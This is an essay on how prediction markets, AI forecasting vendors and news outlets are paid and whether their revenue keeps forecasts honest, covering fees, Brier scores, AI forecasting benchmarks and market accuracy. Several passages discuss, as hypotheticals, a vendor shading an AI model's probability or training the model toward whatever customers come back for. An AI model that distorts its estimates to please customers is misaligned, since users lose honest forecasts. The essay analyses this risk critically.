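# How Forecasting Intermediaries Are Paid, and Whether Their Revenue Keeps AI Forecasts Honest

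## Who is paid when a forecast is made, sold or traded

A forecast intermediary is a firm that earns money by standing between the maker of a forecast and the person who uses it. Bookmakers, the research departments of investment banks and credit rating agencies have long done this. Prediction markets, where people trade contracts on future events, and companies that sell AI-generated forecasts have joined them more recently. Few of these firms are paid for accuracy. An exchange collects its fee whichever side of a trade wins, and a broadcaster can sell the same advertising whether a forecast is good or bad.

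### One question, from its wording to the screen

In the first week of December 2026, traders were pricing the chance that the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, would raise its interest rate at its December 9 meeting.

Someone first has to give the question a definite answer. At Kalshi, the largest federally regulated prediction market in the United States, the exchange does this itself. Kalshi's *FEDDECISION*, the rules for its contracts on Fed decisions, specifies the action (a rise, a cut or no change), the meeting, and the agency whose announcement determines the outcome. A contract pays $1 if the Fed takes that action at that meeting. Trading stops at 1:55 p.m. Eastern time and the contract expires at 2:05. If the Fed cancels the meeting, the "no change" contract pays out, so its price includes the chance of a cancellation. Before settlement, Kalshi may open a review of the outcome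 at its sole discretion.

The exchange also certifies its own questions. In a *CFTC Regulation 40.2(a) Notification*, for example, Kalshi notifies the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the federal derivatives regulator, that it is listing a contract on student debt forgiveness. The exchange bears the cost of writing the question and recovers it if people trade, which gives it a reason to write questions that people like to bet on. Sports account for 80% of Kalshi's trading volume and politics for 4%, according to Pew Research figures cited in *How Kalshi infects the news* (Rupar and Legum, 2026).

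The company Cassi AI has a fairly typical AI forecasting system. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the software generates sub-questions and search queries, retrieves current material, and filters it for relevance and date. Several models then each give a forecast, and another model analyses their reasoning and produces the final probability. The developer pays for the computing and can recover the cost by selling the forecast, trading on it, or winning prizes.

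Suppose a model puts the chance of a Fed rate rise in December at 97%. The market stood at 95% on December 4 (EconoTimes, *Kalshi traders price 95% chance of Fed rate rise in December*, 2026), so a contract that the model values at 97 cents cost about 95. Someone who trusts the model would buy. *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets* (Diercks, Katz and Wright, 2026) explains that the exchange takes no position of its own, so a buyer needs a seller. The buyer puts up 95 cents, the seller puts up 5, and one of them gets the dollar after the meeting. Brokers such as Robinhood bring in retail customers, and market makers such as Susquehanna post offers to trade and hope to earn the gap between their buying and selling prices. Only the buyer and the seller are betting on the outcome, and Kalshi's fee is the same whether the Fed raises or cuts rates.

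Last, a news site displays the number. EconoTimes had already run a piece on the same meeting two weeks earlier, with a headline that misstated the traders' sound number. The piece was titled *Kalshi prices 90% chance of Fed holding rates on Dec. 9* (2026), but the article itself reported a 90% chance of a *rise*. An advertiser would pay the same for a reader whether the headline was right or wrong.

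On television, the exchange pays the newsroom. CNBC earns a fee for each viewer it refers who becomes a Kalshi customer, holds a minority stake in Kalshi and, by one press account that Rupar and Legum cite, is also paid for using Kalshi's data. Between December 2025 and early July 2026, the network published 58 articles that did little more than point to a Kalshi market. Rupar and Legum counted at least 22 cases in which CNBC wrote about Kalshi without disclosing the relationship. CNN has signed an exclusive deal with Kalshi. Newsrooms seek such partnerships to reach wider audiences and earn licensing revenue, according to Axios' *CNN strikes prediction data partnership with Kalshi* (2025). Zhang (2026) reported in *CBS Touts Integration of Kalshi, Their "Prediction Market Sponsor," Into Election Coverage* that CBS has also made Kalshi the "prediction market sponsor" of its election coverage.

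The networks and Kalshi all defended the coverage by saying the odds are newsworthy. Popular Information's *Kalshi, CNBC, and CNN respond* makes a good counterargument. Kalshi's prices are public, so any network could quote them for free, and paying makes sense only if the money buys more coverage than the odds would get on news value alone. This is an inference from incentives, and the contracts that would confirm or refute it are private. CJR's *The Problem with Binding News and Prediction Markets* (2026) found that who pays whom, how much and for what remains largely undisclosed.

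### What it means for a forecast to be accurate

In one of its Kalshi items, CNBC reported that traders expected Karen Bass and Spencer Pratt to advance to the runoff for mayor of Los Angeles. Pratt did not advance. That alone does not show that the price was bad, since an outcome with a 70% chance fails to happen three times in ten. Grading probabilities takes many forecasts, not just one, and a rule for scoring them.

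One test of a forecaster is whether they are well calibrated, meaning that events they put at 70% happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. But a well-calibrated forecaster isn't necessarily useful. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.

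The usual remedy is the Brier score, which takes its name from Glenn Brier, who set it out in the *Monthly Weather Review* in 1950. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better:

- a forecast of 90% for an event that happens scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01;
- a forecast of 90% for an event that does not happen scores (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81.

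Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that in October 2025 superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, averaged 0.081 on a benchmark where the model GPT-4.5 averaged 0.101.

The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, meaning a rule under which forecasters do best on average by reporting the probability they believe. The proof takes one line. If a forecaster believes the chance is *q* and reports *p*, the score they expect is

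*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The last term does not depend on the report. The first is zero when *p* equals *q* and positive otherwise, so reporting anything other than one's true belief makes the expected score worse. If the penalty were the absolute difference between forecast and outcome instead of the squared difference, the rule would reward exaggeration. A forecaster who believes the probability is 70% would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70% and only 0.30 for reporting 100%.

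### Four kinds of income

An intermediary's income, *R*, is the sum of four terms:

*R* = *T* + *A* + *J* + *S*

*T* is fees on trades. *A* is money from attention, which includes advertising, sponsorship and referral fees, as well as subscriptions and data licences, since these last as long as people want to look. *J* is payment from the party being judged, as when a company pays the agency that rates its debt. *S* is payment that depends on accuracy, such as a tournament prize, a trading profit, or a fee that a contract ties to a score. CNBC's referral fees belong under *A*, but its stake in Kalshi also gives it an interest in *T*, because trading makes the exchange valuable.

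Of the four terms, only *S* depends directly on accuracy. If an intermediary's forecasts get a little worse, *S* falls, but the other three terms fall only if customers notice the errors and leave.

Customers can need years of records to detect an overconfident forecaster. Suppose a firm quotes 80% for events that happen 70% of the time. A customer who applies the usual 5% significance test needs about sixty resolved forecasts, all quoted at 80%, to have an even chance of detecting the error. Kalshi issues its Fed contracts on a six-week cycle, so sixty of them would take about seven years.

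*J* has a different problem, because the customer is paying to be judged and may prefer a flattering verdict to a correct one. Errors then cost the intermediary money only if outside readers stop believing its verdicts, since the customer would then have no use for them.

An intermediary with no stake in accuracy can still carry good forecasts. An exchange earns from trading volume, but its traders earn by being accurate, and their profits and losses can keep prices accurate. Kalshi's record on the Fed is a fair example. Diercks and colleagues found that on the day before each Fed meeting since 2022, Kalshi's most likely outcome had matched the decision every time, a significantly better result than that of federal funds futures, the older market for such bets. That test is easy, since the Fed has usually made its intentions plain by then. Kalshi's forecasts about 150 days ahead are more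 telling. Their average error was very close to that of the professionals whom the New York Fed surveys, and they have the advantage of updating continuously.

### Honest forecasts, shading and selection

A forecast is honest if it is the forecaster's unaltered best estimate. Honesty is separate from accuracy, so a badly informed forecaster can still be honest. For an AI system, the best estimate is the probability it would give if only accuracy mattered.

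Shading means reporting something other than the best estimate because doing so earns more money. A subscription service whose model gives a 55% chance of a rate rise might publish 75%, believing that subscribers are less likely to renew if its forecasts sound uncertain. A forecaster can also leave the number unchanged and shade the words that describe it. In January 2026 a Kalshi market gave a 43% chance that President Trump would acquire part of Greenland. According to Rupar and Legum, CNN's chief data analyst, Harry Enten, agreed on air that this was a "very high chance", although at 43% the event is more likely not to happen.

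Selection means choosing which questions to ask or which forecasts to show in a way that misleads, even if each forecast is sincere. Enten's Greenland segment focused on a price that had risen from 12% to 36% in six days. A producer who picks markets because their prices have just jumped will show viewers mostly jumps. Contracts can also limit which forecasts are shown. Popular Information reports that CNN's exclusive deal with Kalshi keeps the odds of Kalshi's main rival, Polymarket, off CNN's programmes, although Polymarket generally has more robust markets outside sport.

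Scoring a firm's published forecasts will eventually expose heavy shading but may never reveal which forecasts the firm left out. A firm could publish only its forecasts of things going wrong, all honest and well calibrated, and still leave readers with a much gloomier picture than its model's full set of forecasts would give.

### How good AI forecasters are in late 2026

In September 2026 an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026). Metaculus is a website that scores forecasts without taking bets, and the Cup is its most popular contest among human forecasters. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that on August 20 a bot led the table and AI agents held five of the top ten places. De Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen,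 had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best people. Metaculus's rules (2026) let bots enter the Cup but not win its prizes, so a winning firm gains publicity, which is *A* in the terms above.

Metaculus also compares bots directly with professional forecasters, and here bot makers do compete for money, $175,000 a year according to Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026). Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question in the summer 2026 round. That gap is too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). It had been 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. Individually, four of the professionals still finished above every bot. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points, so a buyer has to know which bots to pick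 to get professional quality.

ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, shows a similar result, though a more disputed one. Its index gives 50 to a forecaster who always says 50% and 100 to one who is always certain and always right. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, put superforecasters at 68.9, the best specialised AI at 68.8 and ordinary people at 62.8. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human figure dates from a single round in 2024 and that the statistical link to the present weakens every month. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells human forecasts, but the Forecasting Research Institute agrees with the objection and planned a new human round for autumn 2026. FutureEval is the better evidence here because its professionals and bots answered the same questions at the same time.

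*The copier line*, an August 2026 analysis, found that 442 of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench scored worse than the market price they had been shown, and none demonstrably beat it. Harford reports that AI systems match the market on interest rate decisions.

### Why skill makes payment matter more

Until recently, first-rate forecasts were hard to get. Hiring a team of superforecasters cost thousands of dollars and took weeks (Alexander, 2026, *The AI Forecasting Agenda*), and prediction markets covered only a small sample of questions of general interest. An AI forecaster will answer almost any question on request. When the best available estimate was poor, an intermediary that reported it faithfully helped its users only modestly. Once the estimate is good, most of what users lose comes from the intermediary's changes to it.

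The Brier formula gives a rough estimate of that loss. If a model's best estimate is a well-calibrated 70% and the vendor displays 90%, the expected score worsens by (0.9 − 0.7)² = 0.04. That is twice the gap between GPT-4.5 and superforecasters in October 2025.

The adjustment can also happen in training, without anyone deliberately changing the forecast at the end, because a company can train its model on whatever brings in money. That training pushes the model toward its best estimate if accuracy scores bring in the money, and toward whatever customers come back for if renewals or clicks do. A more capable model will be better at both accurate forecasting and keeping customers.

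Alexander puts general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude only about six months behind the specialised forecasters, so a customer who suspects shading can get a second opinion for little money. This helps most when the second firm earns its money differently from the first. The comparison could catch crude shading long before sixty outcomes had come in.

It would do much less for the questions people most want answered. Alexander's examples are conditional forecasts (if the Democrats win the next election, what happens to the chance of a stock market crash?) and causal ones (would their winning be the reason?). If the condition never comes true, there is no outcome to score. Causal questions have no observable answer, which is why prediction markets cannot pay out on them. For such forecasts *S* is close to unavailable, customers cannot discover errors by waiting to see what happens,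 and the remaining income comes from the other three terms. The AI companies already sell conditional forecasts. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on them about a year before Alexander wrote, the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions, and the institute's newer benchmark was still some months from a result.

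## Trading fees: how a venue's income depends on volume

Kalshi and Polymarket, the two largest prediction markets, charge a fee on most trades. The income from these fees is called *T* above. Because the fee varies with the contract's price, the venues earn more from some questions than from others, and their reported volume is a poor guide to their fee income.

### The fee formula

Both companies calculate the fee as

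fee = *C* × *r* × *P* × (1 − *P*)

where *C* is the number of contracts, *P* is the price in dollars and *r* is a rate that the venue sets.

Kalshi's general fee rate is 0.07. In a filing with its regulator, Kalshi describes the fee as a percentage of the "expected earnings" on a contract. Someone who buys at 90 cents gains 10 cents if the contract pays out. If the price is a fair probability, that happens nine times in ten, so the expected earnings are 9 cents and the fee is 7% of that. 0xinsider, a site for traders, gives the same fees from Kalshi's schedule of February 5, 2026.

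Polymarket sets a different rate for each subject. In November 2026 it charged 0.05 on sports, elections, finance, technology and contracts on whether bitcoin will rise or fall in the next 5 or 15 minutes. Economics, weather, culture and most other politics cost 0.01, and geopolitics was free. (Polymarket's separate US exchange has its own schedule.) On 100 contracts the formula gives:

| Price | *P*(1 − *P*) | Kalshi, 0.07 | Polymarket, 0.05 | Polymarket, 0.01 |
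|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cents | 0.25 | $1.75 | $1.25 | $0.25 |
| 70 cents | 0.21 | $1.47 | $1.05 | $0.21 |
| 90 cents | 0.09 | $0.63 | $0.45 | $0.09 |
| 95 cents | 0.0475 | $0.33 | $0.24 | $0.05 |

Kalshi rounds up to the next cent, so its actual charge at 95 cents is $0.34.

These are the fees for takers, who accept offers that others have posted. Polymarket never charges makers, who post the offers. Kalshi charges them on some contracts, at a quarter of the taker rate, according to the data firm Oddpool. In a July 2026 trial by River Markets, which sells trading software, the fees on an order for 50,000 Kalshi contracts were $598 for a taker and $155 for a maker.

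Some venues charge a flat fee instead. Robinhood takes 2 cents per contract, according to InGame (2026), a trade publication that compares the venues. If a buyer thinks a Fed contract is worth 97 cents and can get it for 95, a flat 2-cent fee would take the whole expected gain, while Kalshi's formula would take about a third of a cent. At 50 cents Kalshi's fee is 1.75 cents, and a taker has no reason to correct an error smaller than that. An error of that size adds only 0.0003 to the expected Brier score, so the fee does little direct harm to the accuracy of prices.

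### Why the fee shrinks as the answer becomes clear

The factor *P*(1 − *P*) is also the expected squared error of a well-calibrated price. It is the *q*(1 − *q*) term that remains in the Brier score proof above when the reported probability is correct.

Kalshi's fee on each contract is 7% of the price's expected Brier score. Kalshi earns the most at 50 cents, where the price is least informative, and almost nothing at 99 cents. If traders became better informed and more prices were near 5 or 95 cents, Kalshi would earn less per contract.

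*P*(1 − *P*) also measures how far the price still has to move. If the price is always an unbiased estimate of the payout, past changes don't predict future ones, so the squares of all the changes between now and settlement add up, on average, to *P*(1 − *P*). That average is 0.25 for a contract at 50 cents and 0.0475 for one at 95 cents, whether the price moves in one jump or in a thousand small steps.

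News need not reduce a venue's income, because it makes people trade. When a price moves from 50 to 95 cents, the venue needs 5.3 times as many contracts to earn the same fees, and big events can bring in that many. Fortune (2026) reported that trading on Kalshi during the 2026 World Cup ran at nearly ten times its level at many points early in the year. In a football match, the fee per contract shrinks as one team pulls ahead, but people trade heavily while the game is on. A venue therefore has no general reason to keep its traders ignorant. It earns the most when a question starts out uncertain and the information arrives publicly while many people are watching.

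### Why record volume is not record income

Prediction markets usually report volume at face value. Each contract counts as $1, which is the buyer's money plus the seller's, however little the buyer paid. The Event Horizon's *Kalshi Posts Second-Biggest Day Ever* gives the example of a $1 bet to win $99, which adds $1 to a sportsbook's turnover and $100 to Kalshi's volume.

The convention matters most for parlays, which the venues call combos. A parlay is a bet on several events at once that pays only if every part comes true. Eleven independent events with a 70% chance each will all happen about 2% of the time, so a parlay on them costs about 2 cents but still counts as a dollar of volume. Kalshi introduced parlays in September 2025. In one count by the newsletter Predicted, $14.0 billion of parlay volume amounted to $1.42 billion in cash.

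A year after the launch, parlays made up 61% of the $4.89 billion traded on Kalshi over the weekend of September 12 and 13, 2026, and single sports contracts made up 29% (Ramsey and Gouker, 2026, *Parlays Propel Kalshi To Back-To-Back Volume Records To Open Football Season*). Almost half the parlay volume came from bets with at least eleven legs.

The following Saturday, Kalshi set another volume record of $3.01 billion. Tupikova (2026), in *Kalshi's $3bn Saturday*, reported that long-shot parlays made up 38% of that volume on stakes of $4.1 million. That is more than $1.1 billion of volume from contracts that cost, on average, less than half a cent each. At the general taker rate, they would have produced about $290,000 in fees, less than 2% of the $18.2 million that Kalshi collected that day.

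A venue's volume and income can move in opposite directions. On September 5 Kalshi had what was then its best day by volume, $2.293 billion, and earned $14.5 million in fees. On July 11 it had earned $17.2 million in fees on $2.11 billion of volume. *Kalshi Has Best Volume Day* (Dorson, 2026) attributes the difference to parlays at long odds and notes that takers put up only $540 million of the September 5 total.

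Parlays are still good business for the venue because the fee takes a larger share of the customer's stake when the contract price is low. Dividing the fee formula by the stake, *C* × *P*, gives *r* × (1 − *P*). Per dollar staked, a taker at Kalshi's general rate pays 6.65 cents on a 5-cent contract, 3.5 cents on a 50-cent contract and 0.35 cents on a 95-cent contract. EconoTimes' *Kalshi Parlay Fees Estimated at $400 Million, Net Losses About $609 Million* (2026) gives estimates that fit this pattern, with customers having staked about $7.1 billion on Kalshi parlays since September 2025 and paid roughly $400 million in fees, or 5.6% of their stakes.

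A venue can therefore earn more from the same number of contracts by listing questions priced near 50 cents, and more from customers with a fixed amount to spend by selling them long shots. Long shots are of little use to anyone who reads the prices as forecasts. If a long shot is a parlay with independent legs, its fair price is the product of prices the venue already publishes. A parlay's price can add information only if its legs depend on one another, as with two candidates of the same party.

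A bookmaker has an even stronger reason to sell parlays, since it keeps what its customers lose. Legal Sports Report found that over a year, parlays made up 32% of the money staked with New Jersey sportsbooks but 65% of their revenue. On Kalshi, the customers' losses, about $609 million based on the EconoTimes figures, went to the traders who took the other side.

Current totals need the same care. On November 10, 2026, Polymarket told CNBC that its revenue was running at more than $1.8 billion a year, according to EconoTimes' *Polymarket Reports a $1.8 Billion Revenue Pace as U.S. Trading Climbs* (2026). The pace had been just above $1 billion in June. The company's US exchange traded about $14.77 billion at face value in October, and parlays made up more than 70% of the exchange's volume on one Sunday in November. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, estimates in *Kalshi at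 $3.5B/year* that Kalshi's annualised revenue was $3.5 billion in June 2026, compared with $735 million in 2025. Prediction markets traded $19.46 billion in one week of late September, 80.5% of it on Kalshi, according to ReadWrite's *Prediction Market Volume Hits $19.46B* (2026).

Kalshi's fees have been shrinking as a share of trading volume. Sacra's *Polymarket's 0.3% Blended Take* put them at about 1.2% in May 2026, and on a Saturday in September when volume reached $3.01 billion, they were 0.6%. Investors may value the volume itself as a sign of growth. According to Sacra, Kalshi raised money at a valuation of $22 billion in May and $40 billion in October.

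### Which questions bring in fees

Combined trading on Kalshi and Polymarket rose from $26 billion in May 2026 to $53 billion in July. *Prediction markets' trading volume doubled between May and July* (Radde, 2026), a Pew Research Center analysis, attributes most of the increase to sports. American football has since replaced the World Cup as the main source of sports trading. In the 30 days before November 20, sports contracts and parlays made up about 85% of Kalshi's volume, while finance and economics together made up less than 1%, according to *Institutional trading on Kalshi jumped 4,124% in six months* (Chernikova, 2026). Sacra estimates that politics briefly reached about 90% of Kalshi's volume around the 2024 presidential election.

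Sport suits the fee formula very well. Leagues schedule games that both teams' supporters think they can win, the result often stays in doubt until late, and there are new games almost every day. The Fed decides on interest rates only about once every six weeks, and by the day before most decisions the price is already close to 0 or 100 cents.

Whether bitcoin will be higher in five minutes is close to a coin toss, so a contract on that question opens near the price at which the fee is highest. A venue can list 288 of them a day, though few people have any use for the forecasts. Polymarket charges five times as much for these contracts as for its other cryptocurrency questions. Kalshi's customers also traded more than $100 million on which song would open the 2026 Super Bowl halftime show, according to PYMNTS's *Kalshi Sees Record $1 Billion in Super Bowl Trade Volume*.

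The economist Justin Wolfers helped make the academic case for freeing prediction markets from restrictions, and now has serious doubts about the result. In *I Championed Prediction Markets. Look What They've Become* (Platypus Economics, 2026), Wolfers estimates that roughly 90% of the money on Kalshi and Polymarket is on sports, and calls the outcome a "backdoor sportsbook". The hope was that the markets would bring out useful information, such as election odds or the safety of products. Wolfers still thinks part of that came true, since market odds beat the polls and the pundits, but objects that the venues mostly sell sports betting, and to the compulsive gambling that comes with it.

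Wolfers also objects to questions that some people already know the answer to. A White House teleprompter operator made about $100,000 on Kalshi by betting on what the president would say, having seen the words in advance. Such questions are easy to write and fun to bet on, but traders without inside knowledge may stop trading once they realise that others have it.

The tilt towards sport hurts people who want forecasts by narrowing the range of questions. This is selection, in the sense defined earlier, against questions that would be useful to a ministry or a hospital but dull to bet on. The tilt does not make the Fed price any worse, and it may even help, because the football fees pay for an exchange on which an economics contract costs little to add.

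Many users of the forecasts pay no trading fees. Chernikova reports that Franklin Templeton, an asset manager, feeds prediction-market data to an AI analyst and takes no positions. Businesses that trade to protect themselves against risk would be a better source of useful questions, since they care about particular events and will pay to trade on them, but so far there are few. Greenlight Commodities, a Houston broker, pitched Kalshi contracts to its power and gas clients, expecting a small trade on natural gas storage figures, but none of them took it up. Its first trade came from an environmental hedge fund that wanted a contract on California's carbon allowance auction. When Chernikova spoke to the firm, it had about five active parties.

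Kalshi does not want to depend on sport forever, according to Sports Illustrated's *Kalshi Just Hit a Record $14.8 Billion in April* (2026). But sport made up 85% to 90% of its weekly volume at the time, and sports and parlays still made up about 85% in November.

### Whether vague questions pay

A more troubling charge, made most fully in Gensyn's *The Prediction Markets We Were Promised*, concerns how venues word their questions. Gensyn builds the kind of blockchain technology the essay recommends, so it has an interest in finding fault with Kalshi and Polymarket, but that doesn't make its argument wrong.

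It runs as follows. As a question approaches certainty there is less left to trade on, so the moment when the market has done its job is also the moment when the fees dry up. Vague wording and public controversy put that moment off. Traders go on disagreeing about what the question means, the price keeps moving, and a disputed settlement can keep the market open for longer. Divisive subjects also attract people who mistake their opinions for knowledge. A venue that maximises volume will therefore drift towards contentious and badly defined questions, even if its managers sincerely want accurate prices. (Gensyn would rather have venues charge for running the infrastructure, with the people who want an answer paying for it.)

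The fee formula shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a market asks whether two countries have signed a peace deal, and the news leaves a 95% chance that they have. With clear wording the price is 95 cents and Kalshi's fee on 100 contracts is $0.33. Now suppose there is a 20% chance that whoever settles the question will read the wording the other way. The price becomes

0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.77

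and the fee rises to $1.24, nearly four times as much. The price has also stopped being a forecast of the peace deal. It is a forecast of the ruling, and a reader who takes 77% as the chance of peace will be badly misled.

Gensyn can point to three real disputes, all on Polymarket in 2025. Traders argued over whether an outfit that Ukraine's president wore counted as a suit. They also disputed the settlement of a market on a minerals deal between Ukraine and the United States, and of one on whether Iran's nuclear site at Fordow had been destroyed. In the Fordow case, the countries involved gave conflicting accounts and no neutral party could inspect the site.

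However, Polymarket charged no trading fees in 2025. According to Sacra, it began charging them in January 2026, and geopolitical questions are still free. Fees cannot have been the motive for these disputes, and it seems likelier that the questions were hard to write. Volume could still have been a motive, because a company that earns no fees can want high volume to show investors. In 2025 Intercontinental Exchange, the owner of the New York Stock Exchange, agreed to invest $2 billion in Polymarket, according to the Reuters reporter Saini.

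The volume figures also count against Gensyn's argument that ambiguity increases trading, since most trading is on games with a referee and a final score. Venues benefit from quick settlement too, because traders cannot put money tied up in a disputed contract into the next one. A dispute can also spread a question's price movement over a longer period without adding to the total, which *P*(1 − *P*) fixes in advance unless traders overreact.

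A venue with a reputation for settling unfairly should also lose traders, and Gensyn itself says that distrust of one settlement affects how people approach later markets. Its history of Augur, an early blockchain venue, gives an example. Augur let anyone write a question in ordinary language. Vague questions led to costly disputes and slow payouts, and some people deliberately wrote subtly defective questions to profit when Augur ruled them invalid. The venue slowly declined, although Gensyn also blames the small number of traders in each market.

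It is harder to say how strongly reputation restrains Kalshi. On September 5, 2026, it paid out on a Western Michigan victory over Michigan before the game had finished. Officials put one second back on the clock, Michigan scored, and Kalshi took the money back and paid the other side. The market had traded $18.6 million. Two weeks later Kalshi set its $3.01 billion record. That record is weak evidence that traders would forgive something worse, because the mistake was honest, Kalshi corrected it, and the record came in the opening weeks of the football season. But with four-fifths of all trading on one venue, an aggrieved trader has few other places to go.

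The volume incentive seems to influence which subjects venues cover more than it makes their wording vague. Vague wording is likely to be worst in politics and war, where the facts are disputed and readers outside the market most want a numerical forecast.

### Rebates and cheap categories

Venues also answer their critics by arguing that fees help pay for better markets. Polymarket passes part of its taker fees to makers, reasoning that more offers narrow the gap between buying and selling prices. Makers qualify for a rebate once they handle at least $200,000 of weighted volume in 30 days, and the percentage rises with volume. A maker in the fourth tier gets 15% of the taker fees that its offers generate. Parlays earn no rebate, so the scheme does not reward makers for the least informative contracts. The rebates may deepen markets without making them more accurate.

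Some of the most informative subjects also have low trading fees. Polymarket charges a fifth as much for economics and weather as for sport, and nothing for geopolitics. Kalshi charges half its general rate for contracts on the S&P 500 and Nasdaq-100 indices. Oddpool sees that discount as aimed at institutions that could otherwise trade on CME, a large futures exchange.

A rebate is a share of the fee, so it is smallest where the fee is lowest. On 100 contracts at 50 cents, a fourth-tier maker earns about 19 cents if the question is about sport, 4 cents if it is about economics, and nothing if it is about a war. Rebates do most for markets that are already popular. Polymarket also offers liquidity rewards that do not depend on fees, which it can use to support quieter questions. Kalshi has tried something similar. Its *Initial Market Maker Program Terms and Conditions*, in force from March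 2024, covered all its markets and required participants to quote prices in designated contracts at set hours.

Low fees reduce a venue's incentive to prolong disputes, but also its incentive to write questions carefully. Polymarket earns no fees from either in the case of a ceasefire question, so it has to pay for careful writing with money from its other markets or from the attention that a war brings to the site.

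## Whether more trading makes prices more accurate

Studies that compare busy markets with quiet ones have found mixed results on whether more trading makes prices more accurate. If it did, trading fees would be harmless, because a venue that wanted more fees would have to attract the trading that improves its prices. *T* would then work much like *S*, the income that depends on accuracy. Many people in the field believe something close to this. Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything* (2026) states that more bettors make markets more accurate, in theory and in practice.

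### Why informed traders need uninformed ones

A trader with better information can profit from it only if someone else takes the other side at a bad price. If all traders were rational and started from the same beliefs, nobody would trade, because any offer would suggest that the person making it knew more. Crooked Timber's *Even breaks* (2005), an early sceptical blog post, concluded that prediction markets need "a supply of suckers". Because such traders are drawn to bets that are fun, the post predicted that dull but useful questions would attract little trading and produce poor prices.

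Suppose the true chance of an event is 70%, the price is 60 cents, and finding this out costs $5,000 in analysis. An analyst gains 10 cents per contract on average, so they must buy 50,000 contracts to recover the cost. If only 2,000 are on offer, the analyst can make at most $200, so nobody does the work and the price stays wrong. If casual bettors are selling 500,000, the analysis is profitable, and analysts' buying pushes the price towards 70 cents.

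Higher trading volume also makes a price harder to move. *Price as Focal Point* (Nechepurenko, 2026) cites trade data in which the price movement caused by an order of a given size fell more than tenfold over the ten months of Polymarket's 2024 presidential market.

The same model shows how volume could do harm. Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, write the error in a price as

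*B* = Σ *λᵢ*(*qᵢ* − *q*₀) / Σ *λᵢ*

where *q*₀ is the true probability, *qᵢ* is what trader *i* believes and *λᵢ* is the money that trader commits. Say the true chance is again 70%. Experts who know this put in $100,000, and casual bettors who believe 60% on average put in $900,000. The price is 61 cents. Another $1 million from the casual bettors takes it to 60.5. Whether that money helps or hurts depends on what the experts do next. If they can add money for as long as the price is wrong, the casual bettors have just paid for a better forecast. If the experts are short of cash, or fear that the price will get worse before it gets better, the casual money swamps theirs.

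### Busy and quiet markets on TradeSports

Paul Tetlock, a finance professor (not Philip Tetlock, who is known for forecasting tournaments), ran one of the first careful tests in *Liquidity and Prediction Market Efficiency* (2008). From March 2003 to October 2006, his program recorded offers and trades about every half hour on TradeSports, an online exchange whose contracts paid $10. He kept only contracts on one-day events, such as a baseball game or the day's close of the Dow Jones share index, so that every price soon had an outcome to compare it with.

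Tetlock measured liquidity, meaning how cheaply a trader can buy or sell a large amount, by the gap between buying and selling prices, the number of contracts on offer, and trading volume. Prices were accurate overall, with a mild favourite–longshot bias, an old pattern in betting in which cheap contracts win less often than their prices imply and expensive ones win more often. On TradeSports, the difference in returns between favourites and long shots averaged about 2 points out of 100, and it was no smaller in the liquid markets.

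Tetlock then examined how far prices had moved from 50 towards 0 or 100, using *P*(1 − *P*), the expected Brier score of a well-calibrated price. Comparing liquid and illiquid markets directly could mislead, because traders may withdraw their offers when they expect news, so low liquidity might come just before an informative price. Tetlock therefore used trading in unrelated events. For example, a big night of baseball brings people to the site, and some also trade Dow contracts, although baseball carries no news about the Dow. This extra liquidity went with less informative prices in all six tests, and the effect was statistically significant in four. For the financial contracts, a one-standard-deviation rise in liquidity added 0.02 to 0.06 to an expected Brier score that averaged 0.154.

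Tetlock attributes this to people who leave offers standing without thinking about who will accept them. When news arrives, informed traders have to accept these stale offers before the price can move. Offers that other traders accepted while news was coming in did lose money on average. Standing offers also tended to be offers to buy long shots and sell favourites, which helps the bias persist.

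The result is weaker evidence about today's largest markets. Tetlock's busiest group started at 500 contracts, or $5,000 at face value, so the study compares tiny markets with slightly larger ones. It still shows that extra trading can fail to make prices more accurate even in small markets, where one would expect it to help most.

### The 2024 US election

Clinton and Huang (2025), in *Prediction Markets?*, compared more than 2,500 political markets on four venues in the last five weeks of the 2024 presidential campaign, with over $2 billion of transactions. On PredictIt, which capped each trader at $850 per contract, 93% of markets correctly predicted the outcome. The figure was 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket, by far the largest of the three. (They also studied the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small university exchange.)

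A hit rate is a crude measure because it counts a market as right whenever the price favoured what happened, so a price of 51 cents gets as much credit as one of 99. Suppose ten events all happen. Traders at one venue price each of them at 55 cents, which gives a hit rate of 100% and an average Brier score of 0.2025, where lower is better. Traders at another venue price nine at 95 cents and one at 45, which gives a hit rate of 90% and an average Brier score of 0.0325. The second venue has the lower hit rate, but its forecasts were much better.

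The hit rate also depends on the questions. A perfectly calibrated venue whose favourites all stood at 67% would have a hit rate of 67%, the same as Polymarket's. Kalshi and especially Polymarket listed many markets on things like a candidate's exact winning margin or whether a speech would include a certain word, and these markets were the least accurate. The dates are also a problem, because a later abstract of *Prediction Markets?* gives PredictIt's 93% as an election-eve figure and the other two as averages over all active political markets.

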